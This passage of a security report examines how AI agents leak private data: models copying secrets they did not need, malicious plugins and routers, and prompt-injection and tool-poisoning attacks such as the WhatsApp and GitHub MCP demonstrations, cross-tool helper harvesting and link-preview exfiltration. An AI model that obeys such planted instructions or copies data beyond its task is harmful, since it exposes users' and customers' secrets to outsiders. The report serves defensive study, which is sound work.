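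GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 81.0% of runs where the task required it and in 13.5% of runs where it did not. Li and colleagues call unneeded copying "policy-violating", and it is the source of the 11.5% to 41.3% range quoted earlier for the five models:

| Model | Runs in which it completed the task | Runs with unneeded copying of secrets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 13.5% |
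| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.1% | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 92.2% | 41.3% |

The completion rates cover all tasks in the workspaces with planted secrets, while the copying rates cover only tasks that did not require a secret. MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and also copied the most secrets. GPT-5.2 came second on completion and copied the fewest. A team cannot assume that a model that completes more tasks will copy fewer secrets, so the team has to test the model it uses.

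These figures still do not measure how often data reached third parties, since many of the sinks were local and Li and colleagues did not test email or cloud storage. A secret copied to a local file reaches an outsider only if something else moves the copy off the machine, such as an employee sharing the handover document or uploading the script to a public code repository.

The canaries also included email addresses. In all three runs of a task that asked for a status report on a project dashboard, GPT-5.4 copied the administrator's email address into the report. This counts as unsafe, just as copying a database password does, though most companies would mind it far less.

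The study reports a rate of 0% in a "benign" version of the workspace that contains only test keys. The labelling rule sets the rate to 0% whatever the model does with those keys, so this result can't show whether the detector raises false alarms. Better evidence comes from 81 runs where GPT-5.4 had realistic secrets within reach but the task gave it no reason to look at them. None of those runs counted as unsafe.

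Exact matching misses secrets that a model shortens or describes. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read 150 runs in which the agent had seen a secret but exact matching had found nothing. Claude flagged 12 runs, of which 4 contained fragments of a secret and 8 mentioned only a secret's type or location.

### Why some paths leak more than others

The path a secret could take made more difference than the choice of AI model. On tasks that did not require a secret, GPT-5.4 copied one in 66.7% of runs that went from a web page to local storage, 20.5% from a settings file to a script, 15.2% from a database to a file or similar output, and none from one file to another. When Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results for all five AI models, the kind of path accounted for 62.2% of its explanatory power and the choice of AI model for 32.0%. They present this as a description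 of the data, not as proof of cause.

One likely reason is that some sources return more than the agent needs. An agent querying a database can request the name and role columns without the column of keys. A browser returns the whole page, including any keys mixed in with ordinary text, and the model has to pick out what it needs. The file tool in the auditor example has the same problem.

Lin and colleagues' totals also suggest that over-exposure depends heavily on the path. Of the 11,009 requests they ran on the five existing agents, 2,896 led to over-exposure, or 26.3%. There were about 4.7 requests per path. If every request had the same independent chance of leaking, the share of paths with at least one leak would be:

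1 − (1 − 0.263)^4.7 ≈ 76%

The actual share was 32.5%, so the leaks were concentrated on certain paths, where roughly four in five requests led to over-exposure. This may be partly due to the method, since the requests for one path share a template, and some agents may leak more than others on every path. The concentration still helps testers, because a path that leaks will probably do so within the first few attempts.

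### Telling the model not to

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. Li and colleagues tried three versions. The shortest was a general reminder about privacy. The second listed the kinds of secret to remove, such as passwords and API keys. The most detailed explained the risk of moving data from a source to a sink and gave examples of safe reports.

With the detailed instruction, GPT-5.4's rate of unneeded copying fell from 13.9% to 0.3%, and it completed about as many tasks as before. The 0.3% corresponds to a single run out of 288, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. It is also the best result in the study. The other two models tested improved less, as the rates for all copying, including copying that the task required, show:

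| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 47.2% | 50.9% |
| General reminder | 19.6% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| List of secrets to remove | 4.7% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Explanation with examples | 1.9% | 12.0% | 26.9% |

A general reminder had very little effect. A team that relies on instructions should therefore name the data it wants to protect and measure the effect on its own model.

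That is easier for passwords than for most private data. A company can tell an agent never to copy an API key, but it cannot ban all mention of payment disputes, because the accounts department may need to discuss them. Tamber and colleagues tested a privacy instruction on less clear-cut scenarios like this, selected because models had leaked on them. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's leak rate fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 34.1% to 22.8%. However, the share of Claude's responses that left out information needed for the task rose from 10.8% to 16.5%.

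### A small trial of a guard in the middleware

A guard in the middleware marks sensitive values as they enter the context and checks each outgoing call for them, a technique called taint tracking. It does not depend on the model following instructions. Li and colleagues tested such a guard with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the path from web pages to local storage, where leaks were most common. In 39 matched pairs of runs, the share of unsafe runs was 79.5% without the guard and 51.3% with it. Task completion was about the same.

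The guard lowered the leak rate, but half of the protected runs still leaked. With only 39 pairs, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49 percentage points. The researchers also ran the two halves of the trial one after the other, on slightly different versions of their code.

An earlier version of the paper made much stronger claims, including that a guard cut unsafe writes to zero for four of the five models. Li and colleagues have withdrawn these claims because they could not find any data to support them. In a larger comparison on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the unsafe rate was 40.1% without the guard and 4.7% with it. However, they collected the two sets of runs three months apart, and the task wording differed in 345 of the 387 pairs.

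All the remaining leaks in that comparison were on paths that started from a web page. Some canaries had entered through a separate web-fetching tool, which the guard did not treat as a source. A guard of this kind can only track data from the sources on its list, and it looks for known values. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) instead describes middleware that trims each call's arguments to what the tool needs.

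### Why the two studies' percentages do not compare

AgentRaft and MCPHunt count different events, although AgentRaft's 32.5% falls inside MCPHunt's range of 11.5% to 41.3%. If an agent emails a contractor about Whitlock's payment dispute, AgentRaft can count it as over-exposure, but MCPHunt would not because the text contains no canary. If an agent writes a database password into a script on the user's own machine, MCPHunt counts it and AgentRaft does not, because no third party receives anything.

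The denominators also differ. AgentRaft's figure is a share of paths, each with up to five chances to leak, while MCPHunt's is a share of single runs. Counting AgentRaft's results by request lowers its figure from 32.5% to 26.3%. The tasks differ as well, since AgentRaft's requests specify which fields to send, while MCPHunt's tasks call for something like a report and let the model choose the contents. Neither figure can therefore be used to check the other, and averaging them would be meaningless.

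### Disclosure through clicks

Both studies look for data in the text of tool calls, but an agent that uses a web browser can also reveal things by where it clicks. Suppose a user with diabetes asks an agent to buy glucose test strips, and the agent can read emails that mention the user's recent divorce. The agent might type "recently divorced" into the shop's search box or click on a category of products for divorced people. Either way, the shop can record the divorce and link it to the customer's account.

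*SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using invented customers and three older OpenAI models. Across 1,080 runs, the agents revealed irrelevant personal details through clicks and scrolling about five times as often as through typed text. Another model identified the less obvious cases, so the ratio depends partly on its judgement of what a shop could infer.

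Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started raised task success by up to 17.9%. At least in shopping, giving the model less data can improve both privacy and task performance.

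## Malicious plugins that send data out themselves

Someone who wants to steal data has good reason to publish a plugin that works, because people keep tools that work and rarely read their code. The theft may take only a line or two of code added to the advertised function. The plugin sends the data out itself, so the agent's transcript looks like that of a run with a harmless plugin.

### One added line in an email tool

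Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. The code for its official MCP server was on GitHub, but Postmark had not published the server on npm, the registry from which developers install most JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025, a developer under the account name phanpak uploaded a copy to npm as postmark-mcp, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025).

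The early versions only sent email. In version 1.0.16, the developer added a line of code that blind-copied (BCC) outgoing messages to another address. The security company Koi, which found the change, thinks the receiving domain is another of the developer's side projects.

Suppose the heating company's agent had used this server to send Dana Whitlock's summary to her contractor:

1. The model calls the email tool with the contractor's address, a subject and the text.
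2. The server adds the hidden recipient and passes the message to Postmark.
3. Postmark delivers one copy to the contractor and another to the outsider, including any attachments.
4. The server reports success to the model, with a message number, the contractor's address and the subject.

These steps follow the code of version 1.0.18, which the security company Snyk reproduced in *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. An approval dialog at step 1 would have shown the user an ordinary email. The contractor would not have seen the blind copy either, because mail programs hide blind copies from other recipients.

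Watching the plugin's network connections would not have helped much, because the server contacted only Postmark, which it needed to send mail. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would still have let the copies through. Snyk advised users to block the outsider's domain on their own networks, but the copies left from Postmark's servers. The extra recipient would appear in Postmark's record of sent messages, and Koi and Postmark told users to check their email logs.

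Koi writes that the server copied every email, but in the code that Snyk published, only one of the two sending tools adds the hidden recipient. The other tool, which fills in a stored template, does not.

### How long it ran and how much it took

Koi estimated the damage by multiplying three numbers. It took 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those 300 as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

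1,500 × 0.20 × (10 to 50) = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi presented this figure as a guess. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* later stated the number of emails as fact, without the assumptions behind it.

ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. This fits Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week only because the package was about ten days old.

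The download count is also a poor measure of how many organisations were affected. The npm registry counts every fetch of the package, including those by mirrors, security scanners and automated builds. Some of the 1,643 downloads were of early versions without the malicious code. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists no other public package that depended on this one, which rules out one way it could have spread further. The number of affected organisations could therefore be far below 300, and nobody has measured how many emails each one sent.

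The accounts also differ on timing. Koi describes a tool that won developers' trust over fifteen versions, and warns of assistants copying emails to an outsider "for months". But Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, the same day ThaiCERT gives for the malicious change. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, so the malicious code was available there for about eight days. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, followed on 26 September.

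At Koi's daily rate, between 24,000 and 120,000 emails would have leaked over eight days, but only if all 300 organisations had installed the malicious version on its first day. On the other hand, deleting a package from npm does not remove it from computers that already have it, so those copies would have gone on leaking emails until somebody uninstalled them.

Postmark was in the best position to count the stolen emails, because every copy passed through its service, but its statement gives no number. The company said that it had no part in the package and that its own systems remained secure. The estimate of emails per day is less reliable than the figures of eight days and 1,643 downloads, which are reasonably firm.

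### Testing a definition based on permissions

Security researchers have tried to define a malicious plugin precisely enough for software to detect one. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, calls a plugin malicious if it does its legitimate job but also performs operations outside its declared permissions:

`⋃_{o ∈ B(p)} π(o) ⊈ P_decl`

The left side is the set of permissions needed for everything the plugin does, and ⊈ means that at least one of them is missing from the set on the right.

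| Term | Meaning | In postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| B(p) | The operations that plugin p performs when it runs | Sending an email, with one recipient added |
| π(o) | The permissions that operation o requires | Send email |
| P_decl | The permissions that the plugin declares | Send email |

Under this comparison, postmark-mcp does not count as malicious, because both sides contain only the permission to send email. Adding a hidden recipient requires no further permission.

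The last row of the table applies the definition loosely. An npm package does not include a list of permissions for the agent, so the row uses what the tool advertised instead. Under a strict reading, P_decl would be empty, and every tool server on npm that does anything would count as malicious, including an official one from Postmark.

The definition also gives odd results for other plugins, because it counts a plugin as malicious if its author forgot to declare network access, but not if it steals data and declares every permission. Ge points out that authors on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, write their own declarations, and that OpenClaw does not check these against what a skill does when it runs.

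A more specific permission would solve part of the problem. If postmark-mcp were allowed to email only the recipients named in the call, the hidden copy would break that rule. Detecting the violation would require inspecting the plugin's traffic to Postmark and comparing each outgoing message with the call. The hidden copy also counts as over-exposure, whatever permissions the plugin had.

Ge also tested language models as judges that compare each proposed tool call with the user's task and block suspicious ones. The better-balanced judges blocked 75% to 94% of the calls in the malicious-plugin category. A team can infer little from those rates about a plugin like postmark-mcp, because the judge would see a legitimate call and the server would add the extra recipient only after the judge had approved it.

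### Skills that install password thieves

Most known malicious skills are much cruder than postmark-mcp and take far more data. In early 2026, researchers at Koi, working with an OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign that the company named ClawHavoc (Koi, 2026).

About a third of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others offered to summarise videos, update software or connect to Google Workspace. The skills' documentation listed a "prerequisite" for users to install, which was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and files from common folders. On Windows it was a program that could record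 keystrokes.

The malware runs as a separate program, so deleting the skill does not remove the malware. The skill may contain only text. In that case, a code scan finds nothing, and the skill stays within its declared permissions.

Three of the six skills outside the campaign asked users to install a fake login tool. Two others were working search tools for a betting site, with a line hidden among hundreds that gave an attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. The last, rankaj, posed as a weather tool but read the file where OpenClaw keeps its access keys and sent the contents to a public web service. This is the simplest form of the direct route, and Ge's definition would cover it if the skill's author had not declared permission to read that file.

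A malicious skill can do harm even without passwords. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that it can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. If the heating company's agent is logged in to its customer database, the skill could download Whitlock's record.

The same method spread to coding agents. In late November 2026, the security company AIR reported fake copies of popular Claude Code skills and plugins that install the password stealer MopsStealer on Windows. AIR counted 487 infected GitHub repositories, according to Loupia's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* (2026). The campaign, called TrojanPony, had been running since July, according to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

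OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026) describes a copy that did its advertised job, so a user who tried it would have found nothing wrong. At the end of November the directory skills.sh still listed one infected copy, with three favourable security scans beside it. The figure of 487 counts repositories where someone could have picked up the malware, not victims.

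The stolen data includes GitHub credentials, according to Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026). A thief may be able to use them to change the victim's published code, so a plugin author who installs a fake skill can put other people at risk.

Attackers have also impersonated Claude Code. In October, the company behind the AI code editor Cursor removed a malicious extension labeled "Claude Code 2.1.313" from its marketplace, according to Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026).

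### Why counts of malicious skills differ so widely

Published rates of malicious skills differ by a factor of about a hundred:

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender on OpenClaw skills, early February 2026, as Unit 42 reports | Not stated | Not stated | About 17% |
| Koi on ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi on ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
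| Chen and colleagues on SkillsMP | 17,022 | 83 | 0.5% |
| Sandbox tests that Chen and colleagues cite | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The ClawHavoc campaign explains most of the gap. Without its skills, Koi's first audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the 0.16% in the tests that Chen and colleagues cite. The high rates come from a few weeks when attackers flooded a young marketplace, so they are a poor guide to what a user would find there in a quieter month.

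A sandbox test can miss a skill that asks a person to install something, because no one is there to install it.

Even the counts for ClawHavoc differ. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that by 5 February the Chinese security company Antiy had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. That total is higher than the one Koi found eleven days later. Antiy may have included packages that ClawHub had already removed.

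At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. An attacker could upload hundreds of near-identical skills with almost no effort, so the number of malicious packages is a poor measure of how many attackers there were or how many people installed the packages.

### Routers between the agent and the model

A router is a service that sits between an agent and its model and forwards the agent's requests to one of several model companies. It receives the full context at every step, whereas a plugin that sends email receives only one message at a time. Developers use routers to reach many models with a single key, to pay less, or to use models that are not sold in their country. In OpenClaw, the connection to a model is a plugin, and in much other middleware a user can add a router by changing one web address in the settings.

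According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router checks the user's key, picks an account with a model company from its own pool, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and passes back the reply. The connection on each side is encrypted, but the router has to decrypt the text in between to do this. If the heating company used a router, the router's operator would receive Whitlock's whole record, as the model's provider does, while the author of postmark-mcp would have had only the summary.

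In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers to find out what their operators do with this access. They bought access to 28 on Shopify-hosted shops and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study, the researchers opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent in a sandbox and gave it realistic programming tasks. They sent their own credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through the routers as canaries and watched for anyone using them.

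| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router changed a tool call so that it would run an attacker's code | 1 | 8 |
| Someone later used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took money from a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The 17 free routers make up 4.25% of their group. Finding no cases among the 28 paid routers is weak evidence that paying is safer. If paid routers had the same rate, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time (0.9575^28 ≈ 0.30).

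The figure of 17 could be too low or too high as a count of thieves. It leaves out any operator who saved a credential for later or sold it to someone who had not yet tried it. It could also include operators who stole nothing because, as *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out, routers often forward requests to other routers. Anyone along the chain could have taken the credential, including someone who had broken into an honest operator's system.

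Liu and colleagues drew their sample from the grey market, where problems are most likely. They did not test well-known commercial routers or the gateways that companies run for their own staff, so 4.25% is not an estimate for either group.

The study also measures only the theft of credentials, which can be detected when somebody uses them. There would be no such sign if an operator read or sold Whitlock's address and the details of the payment dispute. The study therefore doesn't show whether ordinary private data is stolen more or less often than credentials.

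The nine routers that changed tool calls could also reach data outside the context. The middleware runs the changed command as if the model had requested it, so the command can send out files that the agent never opened. One router did nothing malicious during its first 50 requests, and another attacked only certain programming projects where the agent ran commands without asking, so a short trial would have missed both.

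An honest router can expose data too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators added them to their own chains. The decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the researchers found 99 credentials in them. In 401 of the sessions, the agent could run commands without a person's approval. The users had chosen some other router and could not see where it forwarded their requests. Someone who checks the reputation of the first router therefore still does not know who reads the data.

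### The LiteLLM compromise

A company can avoid unknown operators by running its own gateway. LiteLLM is a popular open-source package for this. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

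The malicious code searched the computer for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python processes each time it starts, so the code could run even if nobody launched the gateway.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers used credentials stolen through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner in the project's release process. The attackers then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would not have detected the attack.

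Some people may have installed a malicious version of LiteLLM without choosing LiteLLM themselves, because many agent frameworks and tool servers use it as a component. Even a plugin written in good faith would have fetched the newest version that morning if it did not specify an exact one.

Several accounts overstate the reach of the attack. *The Cost of Proxies* cites 240 million downloads of LiteLLM from Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made software images, and says the compromise exposed every deployment. LiteLLM's maintainers say their official Docker image was unaffected because it specifies exact versions of its components, and that their cloud service was also unaffected.

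Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems. Code inside a gateway can read them, but LiteLLM's report, written while the investigation was still open, describes a search for credentials and does not mention copied conversations.

A self-hosted gateway can also leak through an ordinary bug. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recounts that in August 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw that let anyone with a valid login to a gateway make it send the company's model-provider keys to an address of their choice. At the heating company, that could include a temporary worker with a login for drafting customer letters. The maintainers had begun releasing corrected versions on 9 August, more than two weeks before the disclosure.

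## Text that makes the model hand data over

A malicious plugin can leak data without any network code by including text that gets the model to send the data. This works because tool descriptions, tool results and fetched web pages are in the same context as the user's request. Middleware can label the parts, and AI companies train models to give some of them less authority, but a model may still follow a sentence in a web page as though the user had typed it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

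*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. The heating company's agent can read customer files and send email. A stranger has no such access, but he can write to the company, and the agent may read his message.

Whoever writes a malicious plugin can put hostile text in its description or results. An outsider can also put hostile text in a message, bug report or web page that a legitimate plugin fetches. A company can avoid many malicious plugins by choosing carefully, but a legitimate mail plugin will still deliver hostile messages from outsiders.

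### A description that redirects another plugin

The model receives the description of every loaded tool, so a description can influence the model even if it never calls that tool. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, calls this "tool poisoning".

Six days later, Invariant Labs published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate server that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, and to a malicious server whose only tool returned a fact of the day. They wrote false rules for using WhatsApp into that tool's description, directing the model to send messages to a different phone number and to include the recent messages it had already read. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the model followed the rules.

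The legitimate server sent the data out in a WhatsApp message, which it was meant to be able to do. The model never called the malicious server, and that server sent none of the data itself. It only had to supply text, so neither a sandbox nor MCP's separation of servers could have prevented the leak.

Invariant Labs writes that the attack can expose a user's entire chat history if that history is in the agent's context. The attacker used the description to request only the result of an earlier call that lists chats, so they would have got much less from a user whose agent had not yet listed any chats.

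The agent programs in the test, Cursor and Claude Desktop, asked the user to confirm each call. The confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting, but the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen messages.

The user had also approved a different description. The malicious server showed a harmless one at installation and replaced it with a harmful one on its second launch, and the agent programs did not notify users of changes.

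A poisoned description can also do nothing until a trigger appears. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the conversation when the user types an everyday phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead use the appearance of an API key as the trigger. A tester who plants a canary but never types the phrase will see the agent behave normally.

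### Tools that offer to help other tools

Anyone who read the WhatsApp description would recognise it as hostile. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examines malicious tools whose descriptions look like ordinary documentation.

Many tools need their input in a particular form. For example, a tool that finds the nearest airport needs a location. An attacker can publish a helper tool, described as checking the location before the search, that takes the user's current address as an argument. The model calls the helper because it seems useful and fills in the address as its input. The helper's code can then send the address to the attacker. At the heating company, a tool described as checking customers' addresses could similarly take the whole customer file as an argument.

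Li, Cui and colleagues call this cross-tool harvesting. They also studied cross-tool polluting, in which the helper changes the data that passes through it. In one run, an agent looking up Netflix's share price received Nike's stock symbol.

The researchers wrote a program called Chord to measure how often such helpers succeed. They tested 66 of 281 tools from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, leaving out those that needed paid accounts or elaborate setup. For each tool, Chord generated a malicious helper, gave an agent suitable tasks and checked whether the model called the helper just before or just after the real tool. Each test had five rounds, and a tool counted as vulnerable if the helper succeeded in at least one.

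| Result | Tools | Share of the 66 tested |
|---|---|---|
| The model called the helper next to the real tool | 50 | 75.8% |
| The helper received data from the task | 48 | 72.7% |
| The helper altered data in the task | 45 | 68.2% |

The paper's introduction describes the last two rates as shares of the 50 tools in the top row, but the counts show that they are shares of all 66. Once the model had called a helper, it handed over data in at least one round for 48 of the 50 tools.

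The word "vulnerable" is a little misleading here, because the 66 tools had no bug. The model made the mistake, after the researchers had loaded a malicious tool beside an honest one. The study's 75% figure therefore does not measure how many plugins are faulty or malicious, or how likely a particular user is to lose data.

A helper that runs before the real tool can receive only what the model already has, such as the user's question, while one that runs afterwards can also receive the tool's results. The helper obtained data for 45 of the tools when it ran before them and for 31 (47%) when it ran afterwards. The 47% figure is more relevant to a team worried about what its other plugins return, though it may include cases where the helper received only the user's question.

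The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers also tried their LangChain helpers on two open models that score lower on a public ranking. With the helper in the earlier position, GPT-4o called it in 75.2% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B in 57.9% and Llama-4-Scout in 25.9%. Li, Cui and colleagues explain that weaker models often fail to identify when one tool could help another, or make invalid calls. GPT-4o had also generated the helpers' descriptions, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to call them.

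Four existing defences made no clear difference in a trial on ten tools. Helpers in the earlier position obtained data in 49.4% of attempts with no defence and in 50.0% to 59.0% with one. Most such defences look for instructions that do not belong in the task, but a helper's description fits the task. A careless author might write a similar description, with an argument for "all relevant background", so a reviewer may be unable to tell from the description whether a helper is malicious.

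### A public bug report and a private salary

Invariant Labs repeated its WhatsApp test without a malicious server by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the model followed the instructions and exposed the user's contacts. The researchers found this harder than putting instructions in a tool description and had to adapt the text. They suggest this may be because developers train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

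A month later the company did something similar with GitHub's official tool server. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a test account that had both kinds:

1. An outsider opens an issue, which is a bug report or request, in the user's public repository. The text contains instructions for an agent.
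2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The GitHub server returns them, and the hostile text enters the context.
4. The model uses the same server to read the user's private repositories.
5. The model writes what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

The published text included details of private projects, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, released that month. By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

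The server's code worked as designed, so GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching it. The task needed only one public repository, but the user's connection also gave the agent access to private ones. With access to only the public repository, the model would still have read the hostile issue but would have had no private files to fetch. Invariant Labs also recommends an information-flow rule that limits an agent to one repository per session.

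In August 2025 GitHub added a scan for secrets to its server. According to GitHub (2025), the scan inspects data in tool calls that involve public repositories, to stop agents from pasting credentials into those repositories. Like OpenClaw's log redaction, it would miss private information that isn't a credential, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

### Link previews and an ordinary answer

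Hostile text can also reach the model without the user asking the agent to read it. Many assistants automatically fetch previews of links in a conversation, including the page's title and a description that websites normally provide for search engines and social media. People who open the page may never see that description.

Lan and colleagues at eBay tested this in February 2026 with an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They put a secret in the agent's context and asked it to summarise a web page containing instructions to make a web request that included the secret. They placed the instructions at four different positions in the page, with and without a redirect from another address, and worded them to request the secret either whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

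The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. Asking for the secret in pieces lowered the rate from 99% to 77%, probably because the instructions were harder for a small model to follow.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer looked normal. A user who asked for a summary would have received one, with no sign of the extra request. That request would still appear in the agent's tool-call or network logs, so a team has to check those rather than the answers.

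An agent can contact the attacker's server without delivering the secret. When the instructions asked for the whole secret at once, the agent's first request contained it in 96.7% of runs. The figures for runs that asked for the secret in pieces are unreliable. Lan and colleagues report sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of those runs but within the first three requests in only 15.8%, which is impossible because the first three include the first.

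The researchers call the set-up favourable to the attacker because the secret was already in the context and the agent had no security instructions. The 88.1% is therefore a poor estimate for a commercial product, but the experiment shows that the visible answer reveals little about whether data has leaked. In a further test of 30 runs per defence, an instruction never to obey web content lowered the rate from 100% to 66.7%. Labelling the web text as untrusted had no effect. A list of permitted web domains, enforced by software outside the model, blocked every request to the attacker.

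Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reports that Anthropic's tool server for Slack could leak data through link previews. If a chat service fetches previews, posting a link causes a request to an outside website, and the link's address can contain data. This happens even in a private channel, so an administrator who restricts the server to posting in a single private channel could be wrong to think it safe to let the agent post without supervision.

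### Why the damage depends on the other plugins

Hostile text does no harm by itself. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a comment on the GitHub case, names a "lethal trifecta" of conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The attacks above met these conditions in different ways:

| Attack | Where the instructions were | Private data | Way out |
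|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp with a malicious server | The malicious tool's description | Messages from the honest server | A WhatsApp message |
| WhatsApp without one | An incoming message | The user's contacts | A WhatsApp message |
| GitHub | A public issue | Private repositories | A public pull request |
| Cross-tool harvesting | The helper's description | The user's question and other tools' results | The helper's own arguments |
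| Link preview | A web page | A secret in the context | A web request |

Suppose a stranger emails the heating company with hidden instructions to forward customer records to him. If the agent can only read email, it has no records to forward and no way to send them. If the company also gives it access to the file server, the agent can open Dana Whitlock's record but still cannot send it. Once the company adds a tool that sends email, the same message can make the agent send the stranger every record it can open.

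A malicious plugin's description gives the model instructions, and its arguments carry the data out, so the attacker needs only one honest plugin that reads private data. An outsider who can only send text needs the company's own plugins both to read the data and to send it out. One honest plugin may do both, as the GitHub server did.

These are the same source-to-sink paths through which models accidentally expose too much data. In an attack, however, the attacker chooses the data and the recipient, so a path that has only ever carried a harmless field can carry a whole file.

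### How well current models resist

The newest models follow hostile text much less often than those in the early demonstrations. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, tests this by adding attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. An attack succeeds if it achieves a harmful result, such as data theft, ransomware or an unauthorised change to a system.

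| Model | Successful attacks | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank models with similar scores, but the models at the top of the table do differ from those at the bottom. Across the 21 models in the original comparison, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. PromptArmor adapted these from attacks its staff had found in real products, and it advertises their high success rate, so they are probably harder to resist than the average hostile email.

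Other recent tests also found large differences between models. In *I-HITL* (2026), an attack that steals credentials worked at least once against seven of ten models, but never against a Claude model. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, according to a model judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns that this is not evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

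Lan and colleagues expected stronger models to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, and the three models in *Les Dissonances* fit that pattern. But in *FrontierBreach* and *I-HITL*, the more advanced models mostly resist better, probably because AI companies now train them to. That training may help less against a malicious tool that looks useful, since the model would have to distrust a description that suits the task.

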